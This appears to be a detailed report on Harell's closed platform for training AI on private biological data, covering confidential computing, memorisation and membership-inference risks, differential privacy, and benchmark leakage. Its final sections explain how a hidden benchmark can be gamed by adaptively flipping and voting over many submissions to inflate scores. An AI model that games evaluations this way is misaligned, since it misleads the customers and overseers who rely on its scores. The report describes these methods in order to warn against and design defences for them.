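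Public descriptions of Harell mention only one of these controls, data lineage. It appears in Simplify's job-board profile, which doesn't explain how the control works. Harell also hasn't said whether one training run may combine data from different owners. If it may, the lineage record has to show what each owner contributed, and every owner has to accept that the same outside program will read its data and the other owners' data.

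### Cleaning and debugging unseen data

People who train models normally spend a lot of time looking at the data, but a builder on a closed platform can't, and small errors can do a lot of damage. Suppose 1% of the binding measurements have the wrong unit, so that 10 nanomolar appears as 10 molar. Each of those values is off by a factor of a billion, or nine units on the log scale, and contributes about 9² = 81 to the loss before averaging. If the model's typical error on the good entries is half a unit, which contributes 0.25, the bad 1% makes up about three quarters of the total loss. Someone with the file open would probably spot the problem in minutes, while the builder on the closed platform sees only a loss that stays high, which could have dozens of causes.

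Testing is also harder, because an outside builder can write a program to keep test peptides at least four amino acids away from the training set, as Adaptive's rule requires, but can't look at the result to check that it worked.

Each mistake also costs money. At the earlier assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, eight GPUs cost $24 an hour, so a run that fails overnight after ten hours wastes $240, a tolerable loss that becomes irritating when repeated.

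The platform can help builders by publishing the columns, units, ranges and number of missing values for each dataset, and by supplying a fake file in the same format so that they can check that their program runs. Adaptive and A-Alpha Bio have both released real data from the same laboratory methods, and a builder could get its code working on those before paying for time on the private set. None of this will reveal a fault that exists only in the private file. The owner or Harell has to find those faults, so a promise that data are "well-curated" matters more here than in an ordinary sale, where the buyer can check. Harell hasn't published a description of either dataset or said what tools builders get.

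### Protection from the people who run the machines

The controls described so far restrict the builder but do little to restrict an administrator at Harell or CoreWeave. Companies have long encrypted data on disks and in transit across networks, but Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, points out that this protection ends when a model starts to process the data, which then sits in memory as plain text. Anyone with enough control over the machine could copy it from there.

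Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets up an isolated area called a trusted execution environment, usually a whole virtual machine, and encrypts that area's memory with a key that other software on the computer can't get. A GPU that supports confidential computing also blocks outside access to its own memory.

The data still have to travel between the processor and the GPU. On Nvidia's H100, they pass through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary shared memory. Software inside the protected virtual machine encrypts a block of data and places it in the buffer, and the GPU copies the block across and decrypts it. An administrator who looks in the shared memory sees only encrypted data. According to Red Hat (2026), the encryption is AES256-GCM, a standard method that also detects tampering, and only the two protected environments have access to the keys.

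None of this helps a data owner who can't tell whether the protection is switched on. Remote attestation is a way to find out from a distance. Used for a training run, it could work like this:

1. The owner's key server sends the machine a random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
2. The processor and the GPU each take fingerprints of the software and settings they started with, and sign them together with the random number. The H100 signs with a private key unique to the chip. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* explains that Nvidia burns this key in at the factory and certifies the matching public key.
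3. The key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list that the owner has approved.
4. If everything matches, the server sends the key that unlocks the dataset into the protected environment.

The data's owner would then have much stronger protection than a promise, because Harell could not secretly replace the approved program with one that copies the data. The new program would have a different fingerprint and would never get the key.

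But attestation proves only which program is running, not that the program is harmless. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, faces this problem with its confidential service, which runs finished models for business customers. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the full software so that independent auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data. Harell's task is harder, because in training the builder's code may also run inside the protected environment, where it reads the decrypted data. Confidential computing doesn't stop that code from hiding data in a log or a model, so Harell would also need all the controls described earlier.

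Hiding the data from the model's builder also makes debugging harder. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a locked-down setup with remote login disabled and no administrator's command line. The operator has to register the fingerprint of the complete software image before the key service will release production keys, so changing one line of code in the image means registering a new fingerprint.

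### Which of Harell's chips support it

Simplify lists three chips for Harell, the A100, H100 and H200. The H100 was Nvidia's first GPU with confidential computing, and the H200 belongs to the same generation, Hopper. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* includes both, along with newer chips such as the B200 and B300, but not the A100, the oldest of the three. Nvidia tested a partial version on the A100's generation that could keep data confidential but couldn't hide the code or protect either from tampering. A training run on an A100 therefore can't have the full protection described above.

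An H100 doesn't guarantee this protection either. Someone has to switch the feature on, and the server's main processor has to support it. Nvidia lists two generations of AMD processor and Intel's fifth- and sixth-generation Xeons as supported for its eight-GPU H100 and H200 systems. Nvidia's own DGX H100 server came with fourth-generation Xeons, which aren't on that list. The names of Harell's chips therefore show that protection is possible on some of its machines, but not whether Harell uses it.

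The slowdown depends heavily on the job. Zhu and colleagues benchmarked language models on Hopper GPUs in 2024 and measured a slowdown below 7% for most typical queries and almost none for the largest models. The GPU itself calculated at nearly full speed, and most of the delay came from moving encrypted data in and out. Google Cloud promises "minimal performance impact" for its confidential GPU machines, which it recommends for both fine-tuning and inference, but gives no figure.

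Training across several GPUs can be far slower. The GPUs exchange parameter updates at each step, and if each GPU is protected separately, they must encrypt and decrypt all of that traffic. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2025 with four GPUs and found that a training step took eight times as long on average, and over 41 times as long in the worst case. The hypothetical $2,400 fine-tuning job would cost $2,568 at 7% extra, but $19,200 at eight times the duration, which few customers would pay to protect somebody else's data.

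For Hopper GPUs, Nvidia offers a mode called Protected PCIe that places all eight GPUs of a server in one confidential virtual machine. It leaves the direct links between the GPUs unencrypted, which should avoid most of the slowdown that Lee and colleagues measured but weakens protection inside the server. Small jobs would cost more because Nvidia's design for confidential containers requires every GPU in a server to go to the same virtual machine. A builder who needs one GPU for 100 hours would occupy all eight, so $300 worth of work would cost $2,400. Many fine-tuning runs on a single company's dataset may be about that small.

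### What researchers have found about its limits

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) says the design separates the roles of model owner, data owner and computing provider, which Harell needs. But the researchers also reported security problems to Nvidia. They had to piece together how the system works from scattered documents and their own experiments, because Nvidia keeps much of the design private. That also makes it hard for a data owner to commission a complete independent check.

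Physical access is a more serious weakness. In October 2025 a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue presented an attack called TEE.fail. They attached inexpensive equipment to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors. The keys let them forge attestations, which also undermined the proof for Nvidia's GPUs. Intel and AMD say their protections were never meant to cover this kind of attack. TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine and control over its software, so it is of little use to a remote thief. A dishonest insider at a data centre could more easily carry it out, and confidential computing is supposed to guard against such insiders.

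### What CoreWeave offers, and to whom

In autumn 2026, after the Harell agreement, CoreWeave announced a new set of security features. In a one-line summary in its *Newsroom*, CoreWeave says customers control six layers, which cover both the keys and the software while it runs. These layers are meant to leave CoreWeave "out of the customer's trust chain", so that customers needn't rely on its good behaviour. Confidential computing has much the same aim, but CoreWeave doesn't name the six layers or mention Harell in the summary.

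CoreWeave's general security guide, last changed on 30 September, gives more detail on the controls the company already had. Customers can manage their own encryption keys for its object storage. On supported servers, tasks such as network traffic and encryption run on separate processors from the customer's work. The guide doesn't mention confidential computing. CoreWeave's Kubernetes service, which schedules jobs across its machines, runs them directly on the hardware by default, and customers who want virtual machines have to arrange this with CoreWeave. This default doesn't rule out confidential computing, since Nvidia also describes a version for customers who control an entire server.

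Nothing public shows that Harell uses the six layers, customer-managed keys or confidential computing. It may well use some of them, and a young company might have security reasons for withholding details. But a data owner would need more detail than the word "secure" provides.

The customer in "the customer's trust chain" is Harell, which rents from CoreWeave. If Harell holds the keys, these features can keep CoreWeave from reading the data while leaving Harell able to read everything. In Nvidia's version for whole servers, the administrators of the company renting the machine also remain trusted. To keep Harell's staff from reading the data, the data owner or someone independent of Harell has to hold the key and approve the software that may receive it.

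The table compares what a data owner relies on under a contract alone with what it would rely on if it held the key and the hardware protection worked.

| Party | Contract alone | Hardware protection, key held by the data owner |
|---|---|---|
| Harell | Its staff must not read or copy the data, and its controls must hold builders back | Its staff can't read the data in memory, but its software must still hold builders back |
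| CoreWeave | Its staff must not look at the data and must keep other tenants out | Its administrators can't read the data remotely, but it must keep the servers physically safe |
| Model builder | It must not smuggle data out in logs or models | No change |
| Nvidia and the processor's maker | Their products must have no serious flaws | They must also protect the signing keys and repair weaknesses in attestation |

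Contracts offer some protection, and companies have shared valuable data under them for decades. CoreWeave, for example, promises in its *Trust Center* to process customers' data only to operate and secure the platform, and a large company has a lot to lose by breaking such a promise. But a breach is hard to notice. If a rival suddenly has a very good model of T cell recognition, Adaptive can't easily prove where the model came from.

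The builder also needs to protect its model, which may have cost millions of dollars to train. Under a contract alone, it has to trust Harell and CoreWeave not to copy the model it uploads. Nvidia stresses that model suppliers want cryptographic guarantees that nobody can extract their models. Confidential computing could give both data owners and builders such a guarantee against the operators, so Harell could sell it to builders too, and they might accept a modest slowdown in return.

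### Who may train on what

Adaptive's T cell data came from blood samples, and the donors' consent forms limit what anyone, including the data owner, may do with the results. US rules for federally funded research require consent forms to state whether researchers may remove donors' identities and reuse the data without asking again. Where relevant, the forms must also state whether the samples may be used for profit and whether the donor will share in it. Older forms may not mention training AI for outside companies. Harell argues that the people behind the data deserve payment, but so far it has applied this argument to the companies that made the measurements, and its public statements don't mention donors.

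Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy. Many receptor sequences are rare, so one that appears in both a private dataset and a named person's medical record could link the two. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) warns in a memo that combining individually low-risk records can make people identifiable again. This is another reason to find out whether Harell allows runs that mix datasets. A-Alpha Bio's measurements on engineered yeast raise much less concern because they describe proteins, not patients.

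Since April 2025 a US Justice Department rule has also restricted the transfer of Americans' biological data to countries of concern, which include China and Russia, and to companies they control. The rule covers human genetic data on more than 100 people, even if the seller has removed the names or encrypted the file. Receptor gene sequences could well count as such data. The rule covers paid access as well as the sale of copies, and its definition of access includes the ability to read data. It would be risky to assume that a Chinese company's program may train on the data just because no employee sees them. Harell would have to check who owns its customers, and the rule may also require its contracts with other foreign buyers to forbid passing the data on.

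The other worry is that some biological data could help a model design dangerous pathogens. In February 2026, researchers proposed in the journal *Science* that governments sort biological data into five levels of risk, keep most of it open and control access to the small part that poses the most risk. In its memo, EBRC proposes related controls for the US government's own collections, including tiers of access and managed infrastructure, and argues that they would make it safe to open more data. The National Academies are wary of going much further, because they think keeping large amounts of data out of AI training would be impractical and likely to hinder research.

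These positions can be reconciled, since a narrow restriction on the riskiest data would leave nearly all biological data unrestricted. Harell's first two datasets look mostly harmless by this standard. The difficult cases would be measurements of how changes to a virus affect how well antibodies recognize it. Vaccine designers need these measurements, but they also bear on how a virus escapes immunity.

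A closed platform is a good place to enforce all these rules because Harell could check each builder before each run, refuse certain combinations of data and cut off access if the law changed. Enforcement would only work as well as the controls on the finished model, because a builder who has downloaded a model can use it anywhere. Harell has published no rules on donor consent, foreign customers or biosecurity.

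## What a trained model gives away about its data

Harell's September release reportedly lets a model builder take the trained model away and sell it, which the August news coverage had left open. The raw data would then stay in Harell's closed environment, but the model trained on it would leave. Training makes the model useful by fitting its parameters to the laboratory's measurements, so the parameters carry information about those measurements even if nobody has deliberately hidden data in them.

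Memorisation means the model can reproduce individual training records. Membership inference means an outsider who already has a record can work out whether the model was trained on it. Substitution means the model's predictions are good enough that a customer doesn't need the data, even if nobody can recover a single record.

Substitution is usually the greatest risk to a company guarding trade secrets, because the company can lose sales without any breach. A rival could also recover the company's actual measurements if the model has memorised them, or use membership inference to learn what the company is working on. Substitution does not harm human donors, but a model could reproduce part of a donor's genetic sequence, or someone could confirm that the donor was in a study of people with a particular disease.

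### Models that reproduce their training records

Much of what researchers know about memorisation comes from models trained on text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models repeat more of their training text when they are larger, when a passage occurs more often in the data and when the prompt is longer. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) also lists rare or unique sequences as a risk factor for memorisation. A record that resembles no other is hard to predict from general patterns, so the model can reduce its error on that record mainly by storing it.

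Biological models also reproduce training data. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Evo 2, a model that continues a DNA sequence one letter at a time. The researchers gave it stretches of 300 or 500 letters and asked for up to 30 continuations of 5,000 letters each. If at least eight continuations of the same stretch agreed almost exactly, they treated them as possibly memorised. They found 888 such groups, and 85 of them (9.6%) contained at least 500 letters that matched a training sequence with 99% identity. The longest match covered all 5,000 letters.

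Related organisms share a lot of DNA, so the model may have predicted some of these matches rather than memorized them. After the researchers removed repetitive sequences and matches to several records, 22 matches remained, from 14 distinct regions. Dropping every match with a 99% identical relative in the collection that supplied the prompts left 11, and a 98% cut-off left four. That is very few for an experiment designed to produce 2.7 million continuations. But Mao and colleagues needed only the outputs an ordinary customer would get, and Evo 2 had learned from 8.8 trillion letters of DNA, so it was unlikely to memorize any one sequence.

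A model fine-tuned on a small private dataset is more likely to leak that data. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on 1,000 DNA sequences plus 100 random 64-letter strings, each appearing 1, 5, 10 or 20 times. They then gave each model the start of each string and tried to recover the rest. A small model with no earlier training yielded 8% to 12% of the strings that appeared once and 88% to 100% of those that appeared 20 times. DNABERT-2, which is trained to fill gaps in a sequence rather than continue it, yielded 12% to 15% however often a string appeared.

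The largest model, the seven-billion-parameter Evo, yielded every string in all three tests on real genomes, including strings that appeared only once in its training data. The researchers had fine-tuned Evo with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones. Evo memorised the strings even though training so few parameters might be expected to limit memorisation.

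The 100% figure calls for some caution. Counting repeats, the planted strings made up nearly half of the training set, with 900 entries beside 1,000 real sequences. Evo's predictions of them also remained fairly uncertain. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 1 for complete certainty about every letter to 4 for random guessing among the four, averaged about 2.5 on these strings. A model that had fully memorized them should score closer to 1, though the unpredictable opening letters explain some of the gap. The experiment is still a warning for Harell, since many of its customers will probably fine-tune large public models on similarly small datasets.

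Comparable tests are hard to find for protein language models, the most likely starting point for those customers. Many models suited to Harell's first datasets also don't generate sequences. Adaptive's ImmSET, for example, takes a receptor and a peptide and returns a score, so nobody can prompt it to complete a record. Such a model can still memorise the measurements it was trained on, and an outsider who enters a pair that the laboratory measured may get back something very close to the measurement.

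To exploit this, the outsider has to guess the pair, which is hopeless for a random T cell receptor but feasible for variants of a known antibody. The variable part of an antibody's heavy chain is about 120 amino acids long, which allows 120 × 19 = 2,280 variants with one change and about 2.6 million with two. A computer could enter them all. The outsider still wouldn't know which answers were memorised measurements and which were ordinary predictions. Membership inference is a way to try to tell them apart.

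### Finding out whether a record was used

Models tend to be more confident, or more accurate, on examples they trained on. An attacker can use this difference to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker trains "shadow models" on similar data, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles.

*Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (Krüger, Östman and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test on drug-discovery models. Several of the researchers work at AstraZeneca, which has many confidential molecules of its own. The team trained models to answer four yes-or-no questions about molecules: whether they cross from blood into the brain (859 training molecules), cause mutations (3,264), bind to a particular protein in a large screen (48,837) or block a potassium channel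 important to the heart (137,853). The attacker saw only the models' output scores.

In a typical run on the blood-brain model, one attack identified 23 of the 859 training molecules with no false positives, compared with about two by luck. With ten false positives allowed, a rate of 1.1%, it found 100 molecules, or 11.6%, compared with ten by luck. Two attacks together found 53 with no false positives. Models trained on more data leaked a smaller share of it, and only one of the two attacks beat chance on each of the two largest datasets at the strictest setting.

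These numbers come from a test with about as many training molecules as outside ones, which makes the attack look more accurate than it would be on a list of mostly outside molecules. Suppose a rival has a list of 100,000 molecules that includes all 859. At a false-positive rate of 1.1%, the attack would pick out the same 100 training molecules along with nearly 1,100 wrong ones. The strictest setting made no mistakes on about 859 outside molecules, but its true error rate could easily be one in 860, which on the long list would mean some 115 wrong molecules and 23 right ones. Membership inference is much more dangerous when the rival already suspects a handful of molecules and wants confirmation. As Krüger and colleagues point out, a molecule's presence in the training data suggests that the company is actively researching it.

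The leaked molecules are also often the interesting ones. Of the 23 in the typical run, 21 had the rarer result, which was that the molecule doesn't reach the brain. In the two largest datasets, the rarer result was that a molecule binds or blocks the channel. The attacks found these molecules up to 20 times as often as the average molecule with some ways of describing molecules to the model. Molecules with unusual structures also tended to be easier to identify. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (2025) describes the same pattern in models that generate artificial tables of personal data, where minority groups and rare combinations of attributes leak more.

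Networks that represent a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds had detection rates 66% lower on average than the other models, with no loss of accuracy. On the two largest datasets, their detection rates were no better than chance. All the models used standard methods against overfitting, such as stopping training early, so those methods alone don't prevent leaks.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to Harell. The attacks need data similar to the private set, and an attacker could train shadow models on what Adaptive and A-Alpha Bio have already published. But Krüger and colleagues tested only models that answer yes or no. They leave models that predict a number to further research, and most uses of A-Alpha Bio's data call for that kind.

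For DNA, Nemecek and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.79 for distinguishing training sequences from sequences outside the training data, across all 16 combinations of model and dataset. They don't give a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, so their result can't be compared directly with Krüger's. It also doesn't show how many people an attacker could identify with confidence.

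*Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* gives the example of a diagnostic model trained on patients' records, where confirming that a person's record was used may reveal their medical status. Nemecek and colleagues add that people can't replace a leaked genome like a password, and that relatives who never gave consent share parts of it. The concern about relatives is weaker for T cell receptors, since children don't inherit their parents' randomly assembled receptor genes. Some receptors also occur in many people, so a match doesn't necessarily identify one donor.

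### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D has one extra record. A training method M, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

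and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A small ε means that the record barely changes the odds of getting any particular model. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

A bound on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models that would make an attacker say "this record was used". If the record was used, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). So

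TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no attack can detect more than 2.7% of the training records. At the 1.1% rate in Krüger's example, the limit would be about 26 of the 859 molecules; the actual attack found 100. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit is 20% for ε = 3 and above 100% for ε = 5, so at ε = 5 it no longer restricts an attack.

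Differential privacy is usually applied by capping the effect of each record on a training step and adding random noise to the update. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on a small dataset, which has fewer records to average it out. Accuracy falls most on rare records because the model has few similar ones to learn from, and in drug discovery the rare records are often the valuable ones. Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier work on genetic data in which differential privacy protected well against membership inference but made the predictions measurably worse. They also cite a study of models of genetic mutations in which it made the attacks less successful but did not stop them entirely. *Fed-XLM-R* reports that training at ε = 1 kept a model from memorising a planted phrase, but that model sorts mental-health messages, so the result is little evidence of how much accuracy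 a biological model would lose.

Differential privacy's standard guarantee also covers one record at a time, but a company's secret may be spread over many. The largest training sets in Adaptive's *ImmSET* paper have 180 receptors for each peptide, so hiding that Adaptive had tested a certain peptide means hiding all 180 records. The guaranteed ε for a group is the single-record ε multiplied by the group's size. An ε of 1 therefore becomes 180, which offers practically no protection. The same problem affects a donor who contributed many receptors, unless the training method limits the combined effect of that donor's records. Harell hasn't said whether it offers differential privacy.

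### Checking the model or keeping it in

Other closed platforms restrict what users can export. Mayo Clinic Platform, which lets outside companies work with patient data, reviews the companies' code beforehand and lets them export only aggregated results that meet a set threshold. That threshold, like Lifebit's automated check, suits tables better than trained models.

Harell could instead attack each model itself before releasing it. Krüger and colleagues have published software for such attacks. In their tests, they trained ten shadow models for each model they attacked. If each shadow model cost as much as the original, checking the hypothetical $2,400 fine-tuning job would add $24,000. One of their two attacks can reportedly work with as few as two shadow models, which would cut the added cost to $4,800.

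A model that passes such a test may still be vulnerable to later attacks. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes a 2025 method for language models that nearly doubled the detection accuracy of earlier methods. If someone finds a better attack after a builder has downloaded a model, Harell can't take the model back.

Keeping the model on the platform and only answering queries avoids that problem. Harell could then limit the number of queries, watch for someone entering every variant of an antibody, and round the scores to hide small differences in confidence. It could also withdraw a model that turned out to leak.

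This arrangement still isn't fully secure, since Krüger's attacks used only the output scores that a web service might return, though unrounded. An outsider may also be able to copy the model by training another on its answers. The 2018 review *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* cited thefts of models through public interfaces.

Most of the drawbacks would fall on the builder, which would have to rely on Harell for every prediction and send its own unreleased proteins to Harell's machines. It also couldn't sell the model as a file for others to run, though the September release reportedly permits such sales. A builder that has spent millions on a model might well refuse these terms.

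### When the model replaces the data

None of these defences does much to stop a model from substituting for its training data, and the better the model is, the less reason anyone has to go back to the data. Differential privacy hides individual records but is meant to preserve the general pattern, which is what the customer is paying for.

Ten startups might want predictions for the kind of protein covered by the biotech company's 50,000 binding measurements. If each pays $2,400 for its own fine-tuning run, Harell sells $24,000 worth of runs and the data owner gets a share of all ten. But the first startup could instead take its model off the platform and sell the other nine access for $1,000 each. It would earn $9,000 on a run that cost $2,400, and each of the others would save $1,400. Harell would sell only one run, and the data owner would get a share of $2,400. No company would have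 broken the rules, and the raw data would never have left the platform.

The model can also produce an imitation of the dataset. If one GPU makes 1,000 predictions a second, a million predictions take about 17 minutes and cost less than a dollar at the assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Another company could train its own model on those predictions. That model would copy the first one's errors, but it might be good enough for choosing which proteins to test in the laboratory.

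One reply is that the data keeps growing, so an old model goes out of date. Adaptive and A-Alpha Bio contributed only some of their data, according to Timmerman Report, and could release more in instalments. But general improvement may be slow. By the *ImmSET* formula, doubling the number of peptides raises an AUROC of 0.70 only to about 0.74, and a customer with an adequate model might not pay for that. New data would sell better if it covered the peptide or protein the customer is working on, because models do much better on targets in their training data. GeekWire reported Harell Data's promise that data gains value as models improve, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the improved model may compete with the data.

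An owner could also use a contract to forbid resale, limit the model to one disease, or ban anyone from training a new model on its predictions. Mayo Clinic Platform already goes further in one respect by prohibiting customers from mixing its data with any other data. Harell could write similar terms, but a ban on resale would take away a right that the September release reportedly grants.

Breaches would also be hard to spot, but membership inference could help the owner detect them. An owner that suspects a model was trained on its data without permission can compare the model's performance on 1,000 records from the platform with its performance on 1,000 similar records chosen at random and held back. Across that many records, a difference as large as the one in Nemecek's experiments would be practically impossible by chance, even though the test is unreliable for any single record. The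 owner could also plant a few invented records in its data, as researchers do to measure memorisation. Strong differential privacy would weaken both kinds of evidence, so an owner can't have both full protection for its records and an easy way to prove misuse.

T cell models generalise poorly to new peptides, so they are a poor replacement for the data they were trained on. This helps the data owner less than it seems to, because if one model fails on a customer's peptide, a second model trained on the same dataset may fail too. The customer has a reason to pay for another run only if it can get more from the data than the first builder did, either through a better method, as happened with the Protein Data Bank, or by adding its own measurements.

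Customers may also overrate the models on offer. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) examines a benchmark for identifying molecules and warns that models can score well by memorising when information about the test cases has leaked into their training data. In *A flaw in using pretrained protein language models*, Szymborski and Emad (2026) found a similar problem in models that predict which proteins bind each other. Test data leaked through the general protein model they were built on, which inflated their scores. A resold model with an inflated score could take sales from the dataset even if it performed poorly on the buyer's own proteins.

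## Hidden tests and the marketplace for finished models

Harell's September release reportedly adds two services to its training platform. The first is a set of benchmarks whose questions data partners keep hidden, so that sellers can't easily inflate their models' scores. Every model is held to the same standard, and the results are public. The second, Models as a Service, is a marketplace where builders list finished models and collect a fee each time a customer uses one.

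By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a benchmark result from the hidden tests or a model listed in the marketplace. CoreWeave's summary of its agreement with Harell mentions only training and fine-tuning. The services are so new that this is weak evidence about their prospects, but it leaves other people's hidden tests as the only guide to how Harell's might work.

### Near-copies in the test set

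A test set is a group of measurements that a builder leaves out of training and later uses to score the model. If it contains near-copies of the training examples, a model can score well by memorization alone.

*Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap between training and test data for models that predict how tightly a drug-like molecule binds to a protein. Builders usually train these models on PDBbind, a public collection of about 19,400 structures with measured affinities, and test them on 285 structures called CASF. The researchers compared every test structure with every training structure by the protein's shape, the molecule's chemistry and its position in the protein. They found nearly 600 very close matches, which involved 49% of the test structures.

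They then wrote a program that does no learning and simply averages the affinities of the five training structures most similar to each test structure. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured affinities, about as high as those of some published deep-learning models.

When the researchers removed the near-copies and retrained the well-known model Pafnucy, its typical error rose from 1.046 to 1.484 on the log scale. Its affinity predictions had typically been off by a factor of about 11, and were now off by a factor of about 30. The performance of GenScore, a newer model, dropped much less.

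The filtering also shrank the training set by about 12%, which might explain part of the drop, but a comparison in the paper makes that unlikely to be the main cause. When trained on the unfiltered data, GEMS, the team's own model, had an error of 1.223 on the whole test but 1.483 on the 144 test structures that had no close match. When trained on the filtered data, it had an error of 1.308 on the whole test and 1.367 on those structures, so they are only slightly harder in themselves.

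Other benchmarks have similar faults. *HonestAffinity* (2026) cites drops of 0.10 to 0.20 in correlation for several published models on a different leak-proof version of PDBbind. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) found 2,491 inactive molecules that appear in both the training and validation data of a popular drug-screening test. Leakage can also change which model looks best, so a customer choosing between models by their old scores could easily have paid for the wrong one. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) points out that on Graber's filtered data, a method from 2020 came second, well ahead of supposedly better ones from 2023 and 2024.

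Testing only on data newer than the model doesn't fully solve the problem, because new data often resemble old data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaFold3 and three similar models, which predict a protein's shape together with the position of a molecule bound to it. All 2,600 test cases became public after the models' training data ended, yet the models still did much better on cases that resembled something in training. Conventional docking software, given the correct protein shape, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases, so the unfamiliar ones weren't physically harder. A later model, Boltz-2, had over 25,000 more structures to learn from but was no better on unfamiliar cases.

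*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, however, reports that co-folding models can place molecules unlike those in their training data. AlphaFold3 put 449 of 489 molecules (92%) in roughly the right part of the protein, against 80% for conventional docking. But all the molecules bind to one protein, Mac1, and the 92% measures only whether each molecule's centre is in about the right place.

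It is also sometimes right to test a model on close relatives of its training data. A company that wants to make one of its antibodies bind more tightly needs predictions about close relatives of that antibody, so a score on unrelated proteins would be of little use. Harell's benchmarks would be more useful if each score came with a measure of how far the test questions were from the training data. Builders can't calculate this themselves because the platform hides the data, so Harell or the data owner would have to do it.

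### How blind contests work

The best-known hidden test in biology is CASP, a contest in protein structure prediction that has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but haven't published. The organisers release only the amino acid sequences. Teams submit predicted structures before a deadline, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. Biologists took AlphaFold seriously in 2020 largely because it achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100 in CASP, on structures DeepMind could not have trained on.

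CASP needs a steady supply of unpublished structures, which are hard to get for drug-like molecules. In 2024 its organizers asked pharmaceutical companies for unreleased data, but according to Škrinjar and colleagues, they received too few cases, and too many resembled public structures, for anyone to conclude much about deep-learning methods. They note that companies hold many more unreleased structures, along with records of molecules that failed to bind. If Harell could persuade companies to use some of this data as test questions, its benchmarks would fill a gap even if nobody trained on the rest.

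A cell biology contest now under way follows the same pattern. Entrants receive a protein's sequence and images of a cell's main structures, and must generate a microscope image showing where the protein sits in the cell (Baker, 2026, *The CM4AI-AnVIL DREAM Challenge data is ready to analyze on CWIC*). The training data are open to entrants, the test set is hidden, and the contest closes on 1 February 2027. The organisers have published the scoring code, so any team can check how its score is calculated.

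Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has built an industry benchmark for antibodies with Johns Hopkins University. NWQuantum's *AWS and Johns Hopkins announce groundbreaking database for AI/ML antibody design* says that the benchmark starts from 50 antibodies aimed at 42 antigens, with up to 99 engineered variants of each antibody, or about 5,000 proteins at most. The laboratory measured six properties that determine whether an antibody can become a practical drug, such as whether it clumps or falls apart when heated, but didn't include binding strength. The Johns Hopkins team ran published models without access to the measurements, and AWS compared the predictions with them.

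Keeping the two teams apart was a good precaution, but they then used the results to refine the benchmark. A test that changes after its makers have seen the scores can come to favour some models, even unintentionally. AWS also paid for part of the Johns Hopkins work and offers the results through its commercial product, Amazon Bio Discovery. Like Harell, AWS sells computing to the people whose models it scores.

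### How a hidden test wears out

CASP uses each question once. A permanent benchmark uses the same questions repeatedly, and every published score gives away a little about the answers.

Suppose a test has n yes-or-no questions and a model simply guesses. Its expected accuracy is 50%, but it may be lucky. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability of luck adding t or more to the accuracy is at most e^(−2nt²). With k unrelated submissions, the probability that at least one of them is that lucky is at most k times as large:

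k × e^(−2nt²)

This limit reaches 1, and so no longer rules anything out, at

t = √(ln k ÷ 2n)

which is roughly how far chance can lift the best of the k scores. With 1,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, t = √(6.91 ÷ 2,000) = 0.059, or about 6 percentage points. (For pure guessing the typical figure is nearer 5.) A builder could submit 1,000 useless models, advertise only the best, and appear to have made modest progress.

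Limiting submissions reduces the effect of this kind of luck only slowly. Cutting them from 1,000 to 10 lowers the figure from 5.9 to 3.4 points. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the figure, but only if the questions are independent. Variants of one antibody tend to behave alike, so 5,000 variants of 50 antibodies may count as far fewer than 5,000 independent questions.

A builder who learns from the scores can do much more damage, even without seeing the questions. On a 1,000-question test, the builder could submit 1,000 models that each give random but repeatable answers, reverse every answer from those that scored below 50%, and then take a majority vote of all 1,000 on each question. After the reversal, each submission is right about 51.3% of the time on average, and the majority vote is more accurate than any typical submission. The final model should score about 79% without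 containing any biological knowledge.

Few builders would do this on purpose, but a milder form is common, in which a team keeps a change to its model only if the score goes up. GEMS may be an example. Its CASF score fell sharply after the filtering and recovered after the researchers substantially redesigned the model. If they used CASF scores to guide the redesign, the final score is somewhat too high.

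A limit on submissions works far better against this learning than against simple luck. With ten submissions instead of 1,000, the majority vote reaches only about 53%. The limit has to apply to the whole company, because a builder could otherwise open several accounts.

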